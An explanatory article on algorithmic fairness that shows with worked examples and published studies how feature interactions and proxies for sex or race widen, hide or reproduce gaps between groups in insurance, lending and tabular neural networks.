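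In health data, opposing effects can hide behind a small gap. Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, analysed about a million admissions to Australian intensive care units. The death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower for non-Indigenous patients than for Indigenous ones. The researchers split this difference into three parts:

- Age, sex and socioeconomic status contributed 1.8 points in favour of Indigenous patients, who were on average 13.6 years younger.
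- Chronic illness, severity and the reason for admission contributed 2.7 points against them.
- A direct effect of being Indigenous, with everything else in the analysis held equal, contributed 0.5 points in their favour.

The split into these three parts relies on assumptions about what causes what, and none of the parts is an interaction. But the researchers also tested for interactions and found that the direct effect varied with patients' age and reason for admission.

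An interaction can also cancel out when it is averaged over a third feature. Plečko constructs a case in which two features interact strongly, but in opposite directions depending on a third feature that works like a coin toss. The difference of differences is +1 in one half of the population and −1 in the other, so it averages to zero. In the bank example, part-time work might lower women's scores relative to men's in cities and raise them by the same amount in the countryside. An auditor who tested for an interaction between sex and hours, averaging over everything else, would find none.

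When effects cancel, the main effect is zero, the curve is flat, and mean scores and approval rates are equal, so none of these measures reveals the unequal treatment. Retraining the model without sex does remove it if age and sex are unrelated. In the table above, the retrained model would give everybody 0.5, so it would also lose everything it had learned about the applicants.

### A proxy takes over the interaction

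Deletion fails when another column reveals S. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, built an artificial health insurance market in which one can calculate exactly what goes wrong. Customers differ in age, sex and whether they smoke, and the price is the expected number of claims, which has three parts:

- Type 1 claims average exp(−1.5) = 0.223 for women aged 20 to 40 and for men aged 60 and over, and practically zero for everybody else.
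- Type 2 claims average exp(−2 + 0.004 × age), multiplied by exp(0.1) for smokers and by exp(0.2) for women.
- Type 3 claims average exp(−2 + 0.01 × age) for everybody.

Women make up 45% of the customers but 80% of the smokers. Since 30% of customers smoke, women make up 30% of the non-smokers. Age is unrelated to both sex and smoking.

An insurer that leaves out sex can only charge each customer the average for people of the same age and smoking status. For smokers aged 30, that is 0.8 × 0.612 + 0.2 × 0.351 = 0.560. These are the results at three ages:

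| | Age 30 | Age 50 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims, man, non-smoker | 0.335 | 0.388 | 0.658 |
| Expected claims, man, smoker | 0.351 | 0.406 | 0.676 |
| Expected claims, woman, non-smoker | 0.592 | 0.425 | 0.474 |
| Expected claims, woman, smoker | 0.612 | 0.446 | 0.496 |
| Price without sex, non-smoker | 0.412 | 0.399 | 0.603 |
| Price without sex, smoker | 0.560 | 0.438 | 0.532 |
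| Smoker surcharge without sex | 0.147 | 0.039 | −0.070 |

(The surcharges come from unrounded prices.) Smoking itself adds only about 0.02 claims at any of these ages, for men and women alike. But the insurer charges smokers 0.147 extra at age 30, 0.039 extra at 50, and at 65 gives them a discount. The surcharge is the sum of two parts:

surcharge = effect of smoking + (share of women among smokers − share among non-smokers) × (women's extra claims)

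The difference in shares is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 at every age. Among non-smokers, women have 0.257 more expected claims than men at age 30, 0.037 more at 50, and 0.184 fewer at 65. The surcharges are therefore about 0.019 + 0.128 at age 30, 0.020 + 0.018 at 50, and 0.022 − 0.092 at 65. Most of the variation with age comes from type 1 claims, which involve an interaction between sex and age. Without the column for sex, this interaction appears as one between smoking and age.

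Sex also has a separate effect in this market, through type 2 claims, but the mechanism works without it. If the insurer had as many customers aged 20 to 40 as aged 60 and over, sex would have no main effect on type 1 claims, and the surcharges in the table would stay the same.

Lindholm and colleagues observe that the insurer charges smokers much like women and non-smokers much like men. Its prices are least accurate for people who do not fit this pattern. A 30-year-old man who smokes pays for 0.560 claims when his expected number is 0.351, while a non-smoking woman of the same age pays for 0.412 when hers is 0.592. The researchers also trained a neural network on 100,000 simulated customers, and the prices it produced without using sex followed the same pattern as the exact ones.

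The formula also shows that proxy discrimination occurs only if the permitted features reveal something about sex and expected claims differ by sex. The first condition depends on the company. If men and women smoked equally often among another insurer's customers, its surcharge at age 30 would be only 0.018, even though each customer's chance of making a claim would be the same.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a regulatory test for proxies in which the analyst adds race or ethnicity to a regression and checks how the coefficients of the other variables change. The US Federal Trade Commission applied the same logic in 2007 to credit-based scores in car insurance. In the artificial market, including sex would lower the effect of smoking at age 30 from 0.147 to about 0.02 and raise the effect at age 65 from −0.070 to about 0.02. A regression with a single coefficient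 for smoking at all ages would mix these two shifts, and they could largely cancel. The test therefore has to include interactions to detect a proxy that has picked up the effect of an interaction.

### When an interaction amplifies a gap and when it reproduces one

Some gaps arise without the model using S, because its inputs already differ between groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which expected claims depend on a single permitted feature and the protected attribute adds no information. The correct price is the value of that feature. Since the feature has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute, average prices vary with the attribute, and the price satisfies neither demographic parity nor equalized odds.

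An interaction can make such a difference larger or smaller. Go back to the bank and add a main effect of hours, so that every ten extra hours add 0.5 to anyone's score. Women work ten hours less on average, so this alone produces a gap of −0.50. The interaction adds cD(1 − 2p) = −0.18, which makes −0.68. If c were −0.3 instead of 0.3, the interaction would add +0.18 and the gap would shrink to −0.32. In general, with b for the slope that hours have on average, the gap is

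D × [b + c(1 − 2p)]

The interaction amplifies the inherited gap if c(1 − 2p) has the same sign as b. When more hours mean a higher score, this happens if hours count for more in the smaller group. In the example, ten hours are worth 0.74 to a woman and 0.44 to a man. If c is −0.3, they are worth 0.26 and 0.56. (An interaction that is strong enough in the opposite direction can also reverse the gap.)

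We can also compare the model's gap with the difference in outcomes rather than inputs, such as the difference between men's and women's actual repayment rates. If a model correctly predicts the average outcome for every combination of features, including S, its mean score for each group equals that group's average outcome. The gap in its mean scores then equals the outcome gap, however strong its interactions are. By this standard, an interaction amplifies the gap only if the model predicts the wrong average outcome for some combination of features.

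Applying a cut-off to accurate predictions can create a gap in decisions even when there is none in outcomes. Take the test with slopes of 1.5 for men and 0.5 for women, and suppose that these slopes are correct because the test is a poorer guide to women's later performance. Suppose also that random influences on performance are larger for women, by just enough that performance has the same distribution in both groups. About 26% of men and 26% of women then perform above 1. The model's predictions are the best possible from sex and test results, but a cut-off of 1 selects 25% of men and 2% of women, a gap of 23 percentage points.

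In the artificial insurance market, the two comparisons lead to opposite conclusions about the same prices. At age 30, women have on average 0.266 more expected claims than men, but an insurer that sets prices without using sex charges them only 0.063 more. Women also smoke more, and if the insurer charged only for the effect of smoking itself, they would pay 0.007 more. Deleting the sex column therefore reduces the price gap to less than a quarter of the difference in claims, while the smoker surcharge makes the gap due to smoking about eight times as large as it should be.

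A model that reproduces the outcomes can also reproduce bias in the data. In the intensive care study, minority patients had a survival advantage among medical admissions, both in Australia and in a comparison hospital in Boston. Plečko and colleagues suspect that differences in who gets admitted may explain this. Indigenous Australians were 182% more likely than others to enter intensive care for a medical reason. If worse access to primary care brings them there with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier, their cases are less severe on average, and a larger share of them survive. A model trained on these records could learn an interaction between minority status and type of admission that is accurate for these patients. A hospital that used its predictions to decide who needs attention first would then rank some minority patients lower because they have worse access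 to primary care.

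## How neural networks learn interactions with a sensitive attribute

A linear regression includes an interaction between sex and hours only if the analyst adds a column for their product. A neural network doesn't need that column because its ordinary operations produce interactions.

### One hidden unit is enough

The hidden layers of an MLP consist of many small units. The most common kind, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. Write s = 1 for a woman and x = 1 for part-time work, and take a unit that computes

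h = max(0, s + x − 1)

| | s + x − 1 | h | Score: 60 − 20h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, full-time | −1 | 0 | 60 |
| Man, part-time | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Woman, full-time | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Woman, part-time | 1 | 1 | 40 |

These are the scores from the first bank example. Part-time work adds 1 to the weighted sum for everybody. But for men it raises the sum from −1 to 0, and the unit outputs 0 for both values.

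With a continuous feature, the unit gives the groups different slopes over part of the range. Let x be weekly hours in units of ten, and let the unit compute max(0, x + 2s − 4). The output is zero up to 40 hours for men (s = 0) and up to 20 hours for women (s = 1), and then rises. Between 20 and 40 hours, only women's scores respond to extra hours. Above 40 hours, both groups have the same slope, and the output is 2 higher for women. If everyone in the training data works more than 40 hours, the unit behaves like two main effects, and the interaction appears only when the bank receives applications from people who work less.

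In a standard MLP, every unit in the first layer receives every column, and the weights start out random, so the network contains interactions among all columns before training begins. Training strengthens the interactions that reduce prediction errors and weakens others. An ordinary training objective measures only those errors, so training treats an interaction between sex and hours the same way as one between income and debt.

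Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025) use such units deliberately in *Learning Representational Disparities*. Some ReLU units in their network receive S along with the other features and represent the difference between the decisions people make and decisions that would equalise outcomes between groups.

### Attention multiplies features

The vectors that an attention model makes from the columns are called embeddings, and the model multiplies them with each other. Chang and colleagues give the formula for AutoInt, an attention model for predicting clicks. Leaving out some learned matrices, the weight that column j gives to column c is

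a(j, c) = exp(eⱼ · e_c) / Σₙ exp(eⱼ · eₙ)

where eⱼ · e_c is the inner product of the two embeddings. The model then replaces each column's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with 2 for a woman and 0 for a man, and 1 for part-time and 0 for full-time. The product of sex and hours is then 2 for part-time women and 0 for everybody else. If sex attends to only one other column, whose product is always 0, hours get a weight of e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 for part-time women and 0.5 for everybody else. If part-time work contributes −20 points before weighting, and everything else contributes nothing, part-time work subtracts 17.6 points for a woman and 10 for a man.

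### Pretrained models take interactions from the example rows

TabPFN's weights don't change for the user's task, so the model has to infer the interaction between sex and hours from the labelled rows a bank supplies.

Pretraining prepares TabPFN to learn interactions. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator of synthetic tables that follows TabPFN's approach. It draws a small random network, some of whose layers may use ReLU units, and takes the table's columns from the values of the network's units. Since these units combine several inputs, many of the resulting tables contain interactions. The researchers pretrained their own model on data from about 1.5 million such networks.

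*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined how version 2 of TabPFN turns example rows into a prediction. In a late layer, the row to be scored attends mostly to a few example rows. A vote among the example rows, weighted by this attention, closely matched the model's predicted probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.89 over 49 datasets. When the researchers made the model attend equally to all rows in that layer, its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always predicting the most common class.

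A vote of this kind produces interactions without any formula for them. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, 20 are part-time women with a score of 40. The other 80 all score 60, including 15 part-time men and 5 full-time women. If the vote for a new part-time woman gives each row that matches her on both sex and hours eight times the weight of a row that matches on one, and ignores the rest, her score is (160 × 40 + 20 × 60) / 180, or about 42, close to the correct 40. With only two part-time women among the examples, it is (16 × 40 + 20 × 60) / 36, or about 51, because the other rows outweigh them. An interaction can therefore weaken simply because the bank supplies few examples of the people it concerns.

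TabICLv2, another pretrained model, first compresses each row into a single vector. Biloš and colleagues reproduced nearly all of its accuracy by averaging the vectors in each class and assigning each new row to the class with the nearest average. Any interaction that affects these nearest-average predictions must already be present in the vectors.

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* tests this more directly. The researchers gave TabPFN tables in which the target was a·b + c, then trained a linear regression to recover a·b from the model's internal vectors. The regression recovered the product in the middle layers, although no column contained it. In another experiment, an extra column acted as a switch that set the slopes for two other features, much as sex does in the bank example. The researchers could recover the slopes from the vectors of the remaining columns. They suspect that their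 method recognised each row's switch setting rather than the slopes themselves. Either way, information about the switch had spread to the other columns' vectors.

*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's attention spreads across many columns in the middle layers before it concentrates on the informative ones, and interprets this spread as a search for interactions. However, attention weights alone are unreliable evidence of what a model uses.

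The experiments by Biloš and colleagues and in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* used TabPFN version 2. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) lists versions 3 and 3.5 as the latest, and these may not form interactions in the same way.

### Rebuilding a deleted attribute from proxies

If a developer deletes the column for sex, the network can apply the same operations to a substitute. Suppose column a records whether someone works as a nurse and column b whether they have taken parental leave, each as 1 or 0. A unit in the first hidden layer can compute r = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only for nurses who have taken leave. A unit in the second layer can then compute max(0, r + x − 1), which is the unit from the first example with r in place of s. Although the network isn't trained to predict sex, training strengthens r if part-time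 work predicts default better among people with r = 1 than among others.

How well a network can do this depends on how much the other columns reveal about S. Chang and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP to predict S and report accuracies of 87% for sex in Adult and 94% for race in the Law School dataset. They don't report the baselines. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 67% of the time in Adult (men) and 84% in Law School (white students). Compared with these baselines, the MLP reduced the error rate from 33% to 13% for sex and from 16% to 6% for race. It eliminated about three fifths of the errors in both cases, so the result for race is hardly stronger than the one for sex. If all the remaining errors for race fell on non-white students, the MLP would mistake more than a third of them for white.

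We can estimate how much of an interaction would remain after the sensitive attribute is deleted, given this level of accuracy. Suppose that 33 of 100 applicants are women, and that a network misclassifies the sex of 6.5 women and 6.5 men on average. Then 80% of the 33 people it classifies as women are women, as are 10% of the 67 it classifies as men. Suppose also that these shares are the same among part-timers, and that part-time work lowers the score by 20 points for women only. If the network relies on its classifications, it would lower the score by 16 points for part-timers classified as women and by 2 points for the other part-timers. The difference of 14 points is 70% of the original 20. Some part-time men would lose 16 points because their other columns resemble those of women.

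This calculation assumes that the network infers sex as well as Chang and colleagues' MLP did, but they trained that MLP to infer sex, while a network that predicts income has no such target. There is some evidence that networks learn sensitive attributes without being trained to. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) showed that a network trained to tell men from women in photographs also learned to recognise race. For tabular data, Kenfack and colleagues tried to predict S from the internal vectors of nanoTabPFN, a small version of TabPFN that did not receive the sensitive attribute of the row it was scoring. They got an average AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.783 from the original columns. The model had kept most of the information about S, but this does not show that it used the information in its predictions.

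Attempts to remove proxies can make the problem worse. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) tested Correlation Remover, a tool that adjusts the other columns to remove their linear correlation with S. Before the adjustment, TabPFN predicted S from the other columns with 64% to 91% accuracy on eight datasets. Afterwards, its accuracy was 100% on all eight, and the demographic parity gap on an income task nearly doubled.

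The reason is that the adjustment itself depends on S. For example, suppose everyone reports whole hours, and the tool adds 3.2 hours for each woman and subtracts 3.2 for each man. All women's hours then end in .2 and all men's in .8. The linear correlation is gone, but a flexible model can infer sex from the decimals. When the researchers adjusted the example rows but not the rows to be scored, TabPFN's accuracy in predicting S on the income task fell to 54%.

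### When a network misses a pattern in the minority

A network can also fail to learn a real interaction. In the earlier test example, suppose instead that the correct slopes are 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men, and that 5% of the applicants are women. A model that fits a single slope to everyone arrives at 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.55, which is almost the men's slope.

With a cut-off of 1, a model with the correct slopes would select 25% of the women and 2% of the men. The model with the single slope selects 3% of each. It has no demographic parity gap and no sensitive interaction, and switching an applicant's sex never changes the score. But it rejects six out of seven of the women whom the correct model would select.

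A neural network can fit both slopes, but it learns the minority's pattern slowly. Consider again the unit that outputs h = 1 for part-time women and 0 for everyone else. Let the score be 60 − vh, with v starting at 0 and a correct value of 20. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the average error. Only part-time women provide any information about v, so if they make up a share q of the rows and the error is half the squared difference,

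v(t) = 20 × (1 − e^(−qt))

where t is the number of steps times the step size. It takes 2.3/q to reach 18 of the 20 points, which is 11.5 if part-time women are 20% of the applicants and 230 if they are 1%.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse the problem for models in general. They split the training loss into a majority part L₁ and a minority part L₀, and assume that:

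- both parts are smooth, and their curvature changes at a rate of at most M
- wherever the slope of L₁ is at most c, its curvature is at least δ in absolute value in every direction
- the slope and curvature of L₀ never exceed a small number τ, which must be less than c/2, δ/8 and δ²/(32M)

Under these conditions, and if no solution lies too close to the edge of the region considered, every solution for the full data lies within 4τ/δ of a predictor that ignores the minority completely. The researchers call this a stereotypical predictor.

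For linear regression they derive a simpler bound, which depends on how many rows the minority has and how much its features vary compared with the majority's. In the test example, the bound means the fitted slope can differ from the men's slope by at most 2 × (5/95) × (1 + 1) = 0.21, and it actually differs by 0.05.

ReLU networks do not meet the assumptions exactly. Their loss has kinks, and doubling a unit's incoming weights while halving its outgoing weight changes no prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction. Bachoc and colleagues reply that adding a small penalty on the weights almost always removes flat directions from a smooth loss.

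They also prove a lower bound on how long it takes to move away from a stereotypical predictor. Training takes at least log(1/ε)/Λ time to shrink the remaining distance to the full solution to a fraction ε of its initial value, where Λ is the largest curvature of the loss. In their simplest example, shrinking the distance to a hundredth takes about 460 steps of size 0.01. The bound applies only if training passes through the stereotypical predictor, and it hardly depends on the size of the minority.

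More training cannot help if the model has no way to treat the groups differently. In the same example, both groups share one parameter. If the minority's weight is 1% of the majority's, even perfect training moves that parameter only 1% of the way to the minority's best value. The single slope of 0.55 has the same problem.

The researchers trained TabNet, an attention-based network for tabular data, on the Adult dataset. Their minority was high-income women, who made up 3% of the training rows. Averaged over three runs, the network needed 416% more passes through the data to reach 90% accuracy on this minority than to reach 90% on all training rows. At that rate, a network that needed 10 passes for the whole training set would need about 52 for high-income women. The researchers saw the same pattern with another training method and with gradient-boosted trees.

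This result does not show that the network was slow to learn an interaction with sex, because the researchers defined the minority by income as well as sex, and income is what the network had to predict. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes. The network might therefore have been slow to recognise high earners among men too. Separating the two explanations would require comparing high-income women with high-income men.

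### Training time, dropout, weight decay and depth

Longer training gives a network time to learn minority patterns, but also leads it to learn interactions that do not hold for new data. According to *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), networks mainly learn interactions among few features at first, then learn more interactions among many features when they start to overfit. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) reports the same sequence and finds that interactions among few features carry over much better to new data.

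An interaction between sex and hours involves only two features, so a network could learn it early. If the network has to infer sex from several proxies, the interaction involves more features, and the network might learn it later. Stopping training early would then suppress interactions through proxies more than interactions with S. This is only an inference, since these papers classify interactions by their number of features, not by whether one of them is sensitive.

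Dropout randomly switches off inputs or units during training. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) shows that dropout slows the learning of interactions, especially those among many features. If each input has a 50% chance of being switched off, a single feature is available in half of the training steps, a given pair in a quarter and a given triple in an eighth. The paper finds that the best dropout rate is lower when the data contain important interactions. Dropout does not target interactions with the sensitive attribute, so using it to weaken them also weakens useful ones.

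Weight decay penalizes large weights, and it shrinks interactions most for small groups. In the example with v, a penalty of (λ/2)v² lowers the best value of v from 20 to 20q/(q + λ). With λ = 0.01, this is 19 if part-time women are 20% of the applicants, 10 if they are 1%, and 1.8 if they are 0.1%.

A network needs little depth to learn an interaction with S. One hidden layer is enough, and a second is enough to rebuild S from proxies first, as in the example with nurses. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found that TabPFN-3 performed almost as well on eight medical datasets with half of its 24 blocks, although it measured predictive performance, not interactions. On images, Bachoc and colleagues found that larger networks learned the minority with less delay. When they cut one class to 1% of its normal size, the delay was 450% for the smallest network and 145% for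 the largest. They recommend larger networks and longer training, but warn that large networks may also learn spurious correlations.

### Additive networks

Some networks allow only the interactions that a developer has chosen. An additive network trains a separate small network for each column and adds up their outputs. To include an interaction between sex and hours, the developer has to add another small network that receives only those two columns. Dubbeldam and colleagues use the term "modeling" interactions only for designs like this, which have separate parameters for each interaction. In a table with 50 columns, 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs include the sensitive attribute, and the developer can review each of those by name.

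If the developer leaves out the pair of sex and hours, training cannot add an interaction between them to the sum of outputs, though one can still appear when the model converts log-odds into probabilities. But leaving out the pair also forces hours to have the same effect on that sum for men and women, even if the true effects differ, as with the single slope for test results.

Leaving out the 49 pairs does not stop proxies from interacting either. Suppose the developer omits sex but includes the pair of occupation and hours. Suppose also that 70% of part-time nurses and 5% of part-time drivers are women. If part-time work lowers the correct score by 20 points for women only, the network learns a penalty of 14 points for part-time nurses and 1 point for part-time drivers. The developer would know to check this pair too only if they recognised occupation as a proxy for sex.

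## What experiments show

We can calculate how large a gap a given interaction produces, but we need experiments to measure how large the interactions in trained networks are and how much of the gap between groups comes from them.

### An experiment that changes only the interaction

Take the bank's term c(S − p)(X − m) from the earlier example, in which a fifth of the applicants are women and women work ten hours a week less than men on average. A researcher could generate several sets of applicants that differ only in c, train the same network several times on each set, and compare the gaps. Sex would have no main effect in any of them, at least under independent weighting. From the formula cD(1 − 2p), the interaction should contribute these gaps in the mean score:

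| c | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.18 |

A trained network might fall below these values because it learns the patterns of small groups slowly, or exceed them because it learns chance patterns in its training data. The experiment would measure that error, which cannot be calculated from the formula.

A limited literature search found no experiment on a neural tabular model that varies only the strength of an interaction with a sensitive attribute, though one may exist. Lindholm and colleagues came close. They built an interaction between sex and age into an artificial insurance market and trained a neural network on it, but they used only one interaction strength, so there is no other to compare it with. The studies below mostly use real data, and each changes something else along with the interaction.

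### Networks built to model interactions

In 2023, Chang and colleagues compared a plain MLP with AutoInt, the attention model that computes a weight for every pair of columns. They also tested a stripped-down version of their own model, FairInt, which computes weights only for pairs that include the sensitive attribute, S. At prediction time, all the models received a reconstruction of S, which a separate network inferred from the other columns, instead of its true value.

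These are the gaps on the four datasets. The equalized odds gap here is the sum of the between-group differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, not the larger of the two.

| Dataset and S | Gap | Plain MLP | AutoInt | Pairs with S only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Demographic parity | 0.1864 | 0.2038 | 0.1928 |
| | Equalized odds | 0.1013 | 0.1027 | 0.1347 |
| Law School, race | Demographic parity | 0.0386 | 0.0441 | 0.0448 |
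| | Equalized odds | 0.0187 | 0.0247 | 0.0277 |
| Bank Marketing, marital status | Demographic parity | 0.0360 | 0.0389 | 0.0440 |
| | Equalized odds | 0.0545 | 0.0754 | 0.0973 |
| Diabetes, sex | Demographic parity | 0.0075 | 0.0057 | 0.0104 |
| | Equalized odds | 0.0085 | 0.0115 | 0.0132 |

AutoInt's demographic parity gap was larger than the MLP's by 9% on Adult, 14% on Law School and 8% on Bank Marketing, but 24% smaller on Diabetes. Its equalized odds gap was larger on all four datasets, by 1%, 32%, 38% and 35% respectively. The version with only the sensitive pairs had larger gaps than the MLP in all eight comparisons. Its gaps were also larger than AutoInt's, except for demographic parity on Adult.

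(These percentages come from the table. Several of those in the paper's text don't match it. For example, the text puts the rise in the equalized odds gap on Bank Marketing at 37% for the version with only the sensitive pairs, but the table implies 79%.)

Chang and colleagues conclude that AutoInt learns biased interactions along with useful ones. That is plausible, but the comparison does little to rule out other explanations.

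The researchers report a single value for each model and dataset, with no repeated runs or error bars. Retraining a network from different random weights would give somewhat different gaps. If AutoInt made no real difference, the equalized odds gap would still rise on all four datasets by chance one time in sixteen. The Diabetes figures are especially weak. If the researchers tested on a fifth of the 101,766 records, with equal numbers of men and women, and the model predicted "yes" for 40% of them, the standard error of the demographic parity gap would be about 0.007, as large as the MLP's whole gap.

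The MLP also models interactions. A single hidden unit is enough to produce one, and the MLP for Adult has 96 hidden units. The experiment therefore compares two ways of learning interactions, and nobody measured how strong the sensitive interactions were in either model.

A gap in decisions also depends on how many favourable decisions a model makes. Suppose women's scores are, on average, half a standard deviation lower than men's. A cut-off that approves 10% of men then leaves a gap of 6 percentage points, while one that approves 50% leaves a gap of 19. The paper doesn't give the overall rate of favourable decisions for each model. If AutoInt predicted more high incomes than the MLP, that could account for some of the wider gap on Adult.

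The version with only the sensitive pairs concentrates on the interactions in question, but its larger gaps could come from a main effect of S. After combining the other columns, the model adds a separate term computed from the reconstructed attribute alone, which Chang and colleagues included to strengthen the information about S. This version also predicted less accurately than the MLP on three of the four datasets. On Adult, its AUC was 0.889, compared with 0.910 for the MLP.

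The repair doesn't identify the cause either. Penalizing both the interactions and the predictions reduced the equalized odds gap on Adult from 0.135 to 0.053, but a plain MLP with only its predictions penalized reached 0.055. The interaction penalty made more difference on the other datasets, where the full model's equalized odds gap was 27% to 46% smaller than the penalized MLP's.

Chang and colleagues also examined the attention weights between sex and the other columns on Adult, in four versions of their model with different combinations of penalties. In the fairest version, these weights varied less from person to person, and the average weight on the family relationship column was lower. This fits their account, because a weight that is the same for everyone can't make a column count more for women. But the weights must add up to one, so a lower weight on one column means a higher weight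 elsewhere. A column's weight is also not the same as its effect on the score.

Later comparisons used pretrained models and found a similar pattern. In the census tasks of Kenfack and colleagues (2026), TabPFN-2.5 had somewhat larger gaps than logistic regression, which is additive in log-odds. But the two models differ in many other ways, including TabPFN's ability to fit curves in a single feature.

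### Flexible models in lending

Curves matter here because they can widen a gap between groups without any interaction at all. Suppose that a lender knows only its borrowers' incomes, and that default depends only on income. There are two groups of 30 borrowers:

| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 15% | 3% | 3% |
| Best straight-line prediction | 13% | 7% | 1% |
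| Borrowers in group A | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Borrowers in group B | 2 | 14 | 14 |

The straight-line model predicts an average default rate of 9.4% for group A and 4.6% for group B, a gap of 4.8 points. A flexible model gets the three rates right and predicts 10.2% and 3.8%, which widens the gap to 6.4 points. It does this without inferring anyone's group, and knowing the group would not improve its predictions. It also cannot contain an interaction, because it has only one input.

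In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) distinguish this kind of effect from what they call triangulation, in which a model uses permitted features to infer a characteristic that the lender left out. They predicted default on US mortgages with traditional and machine learning models, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In their model of a credit market, the switch also increased differences in interest rates between and within groups, which they attribute mainly to the flexibility of machine learning rather than to triangulation.

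An interaction with race that a model learns through proxies would most naturally count as triangulation, while an interaction between income and loan size would count as flexibility. So the best-known evidence from lending suggests that sensitive interactions were not the main reason the disparities grew. That evidence comes from one market, though, and the machine learning model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A neural network trained on other data could rely more on proxies.

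The comparison also concerns the change from one kind of model to another, so it won't reveal a proxy effect that is the same in both. A traditional model can already reflect race indirectly. In Yang and Dobbie's regression, for example, leaving out race increased the weight on a criminal record.

More recent studies use lenders' own data. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US fintech platform whose models exclude race and gender. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) compares logistic regression with gradient boosting and a neural network on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year.

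Records like these are more realistic than Adult, which researchers use as a stand-in for financial decisions. But a difference between logistic regression and a neural network on a lender's data is ambiguous in the same way as the difference between the straight line and the curve above. To attribute it to sensitive interactions, a researcher would need an intermediate model that can fit a curve to each feature but has no joint terms, and a second that adds only the joint terms with S. The additive networks described earlier would make this possible.

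### Taking the sensitive attribute away from a trained network

One can remove S from a single trained network, instead of comparing two models, and see how much of the gap disappears. *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (2021) comes closest to a controlled version of this test. It uses synthetic data with a sensitive feature, a feature that predicts the outcome and an irrelevant feature, so the effect each should have is known in advance. It then removes the features one at a time from an attention network.

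When the sensitive feature was unrelated to the outcome, the network still used it, and removing it made the decisions fairer. When the predictive feature was correlated with the sensitive one, removing the sensitive feature made little difference to fairness or accuracy. The second result is the familiar proxy problem, in data designed to contain the correlation. But removing a feature removes both its main effect and all its interactions, so neither result shows how much each contributed.

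Kokhlikyan and colleagues did something similar with real data in 2022. They trained a network with gender and race as inputs, then replaced both with a code for "missing" in the test data without retraining. The gaps here are the differences between the highest and lowest rates among all combinations of gender and race:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Favourable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
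| Law school, original | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Law school, masked | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Adult, original | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Adult, masked | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Masking reduced the gap in favourable predictions by about a third on the law school data and a fifth on Adult. This reduction combines the main effects of gender and race with the effects of all interactions involving them. The interactions alone could have a larger effect, because a main effect and an interaction can partly cancel. The result also depends on how the network handles the mask code, which may not have appeared in the training data.

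Most of the gap in true positive rates remained on both datasets. Some of it may come from real differences between the groups' other features and some from proxies, and the masking test can't separate the two.

Another test shows that a proxy can stand in for a removed attribute. The law school data contain a second, coarser column for race. Removing gender and the finer race column and then retraining raised the true positive rate for Black women from 0.77 to 0.83 when Kokhlikyan and colleagues also excluded the coarser column, but only from 0.76 to 0.77 when they left it in.

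The law school results have two weaknesses. Some of the groups are small, and the paper gives no error bars. The whole dataset has 747 Black women, of whom 580 passed the bar exam. If the researchers tested on a fifth of the records, the improvement from 0.77 to 0.83 amounts to about seven women. The gap of 0.55 depends on an even smaller group. Since no rate can exceed 1, some group must have had a true positive rate of 0.45 or less, and apart from white graduates and Black women, no group in the data has more than 443 people who passed.

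The other weakness is that the network predicts badly. About 95% of the people in the dataset passed the bar exam, so a rule that predicts "pass" for everybody would be right 95% of the time and have no gaps of any kind. The original network was right 87% of the time. Unless the test data had a very different mix of passes and failures from the full dataset, the network was less accurate than this rule and also made unequal errors. Its training may have put extra weight on the few who failed, which can be sensible, but the paper doesn't mention this.

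#### Interaction scores before and after a repair

Kokhlikyan and colleagues are also among the few who measured sensitive interactions in a neural tabular model before and after reducing a gap between groups. To reduce it, they trained the network to make uninformative predictions when given only the protected attributes. On the law school data, this raised the true positive rate for Black women from 0.77 to 0.90 and lowered it for white men from 0.96 to 0.94, while accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.86.

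They then scored every pair of features with a general method for measuring interactions and drew the scores as heatmaps. In the original network, gender interacted fairly strongly with age, and race with full-time status. After the repair, these interactions had faded.

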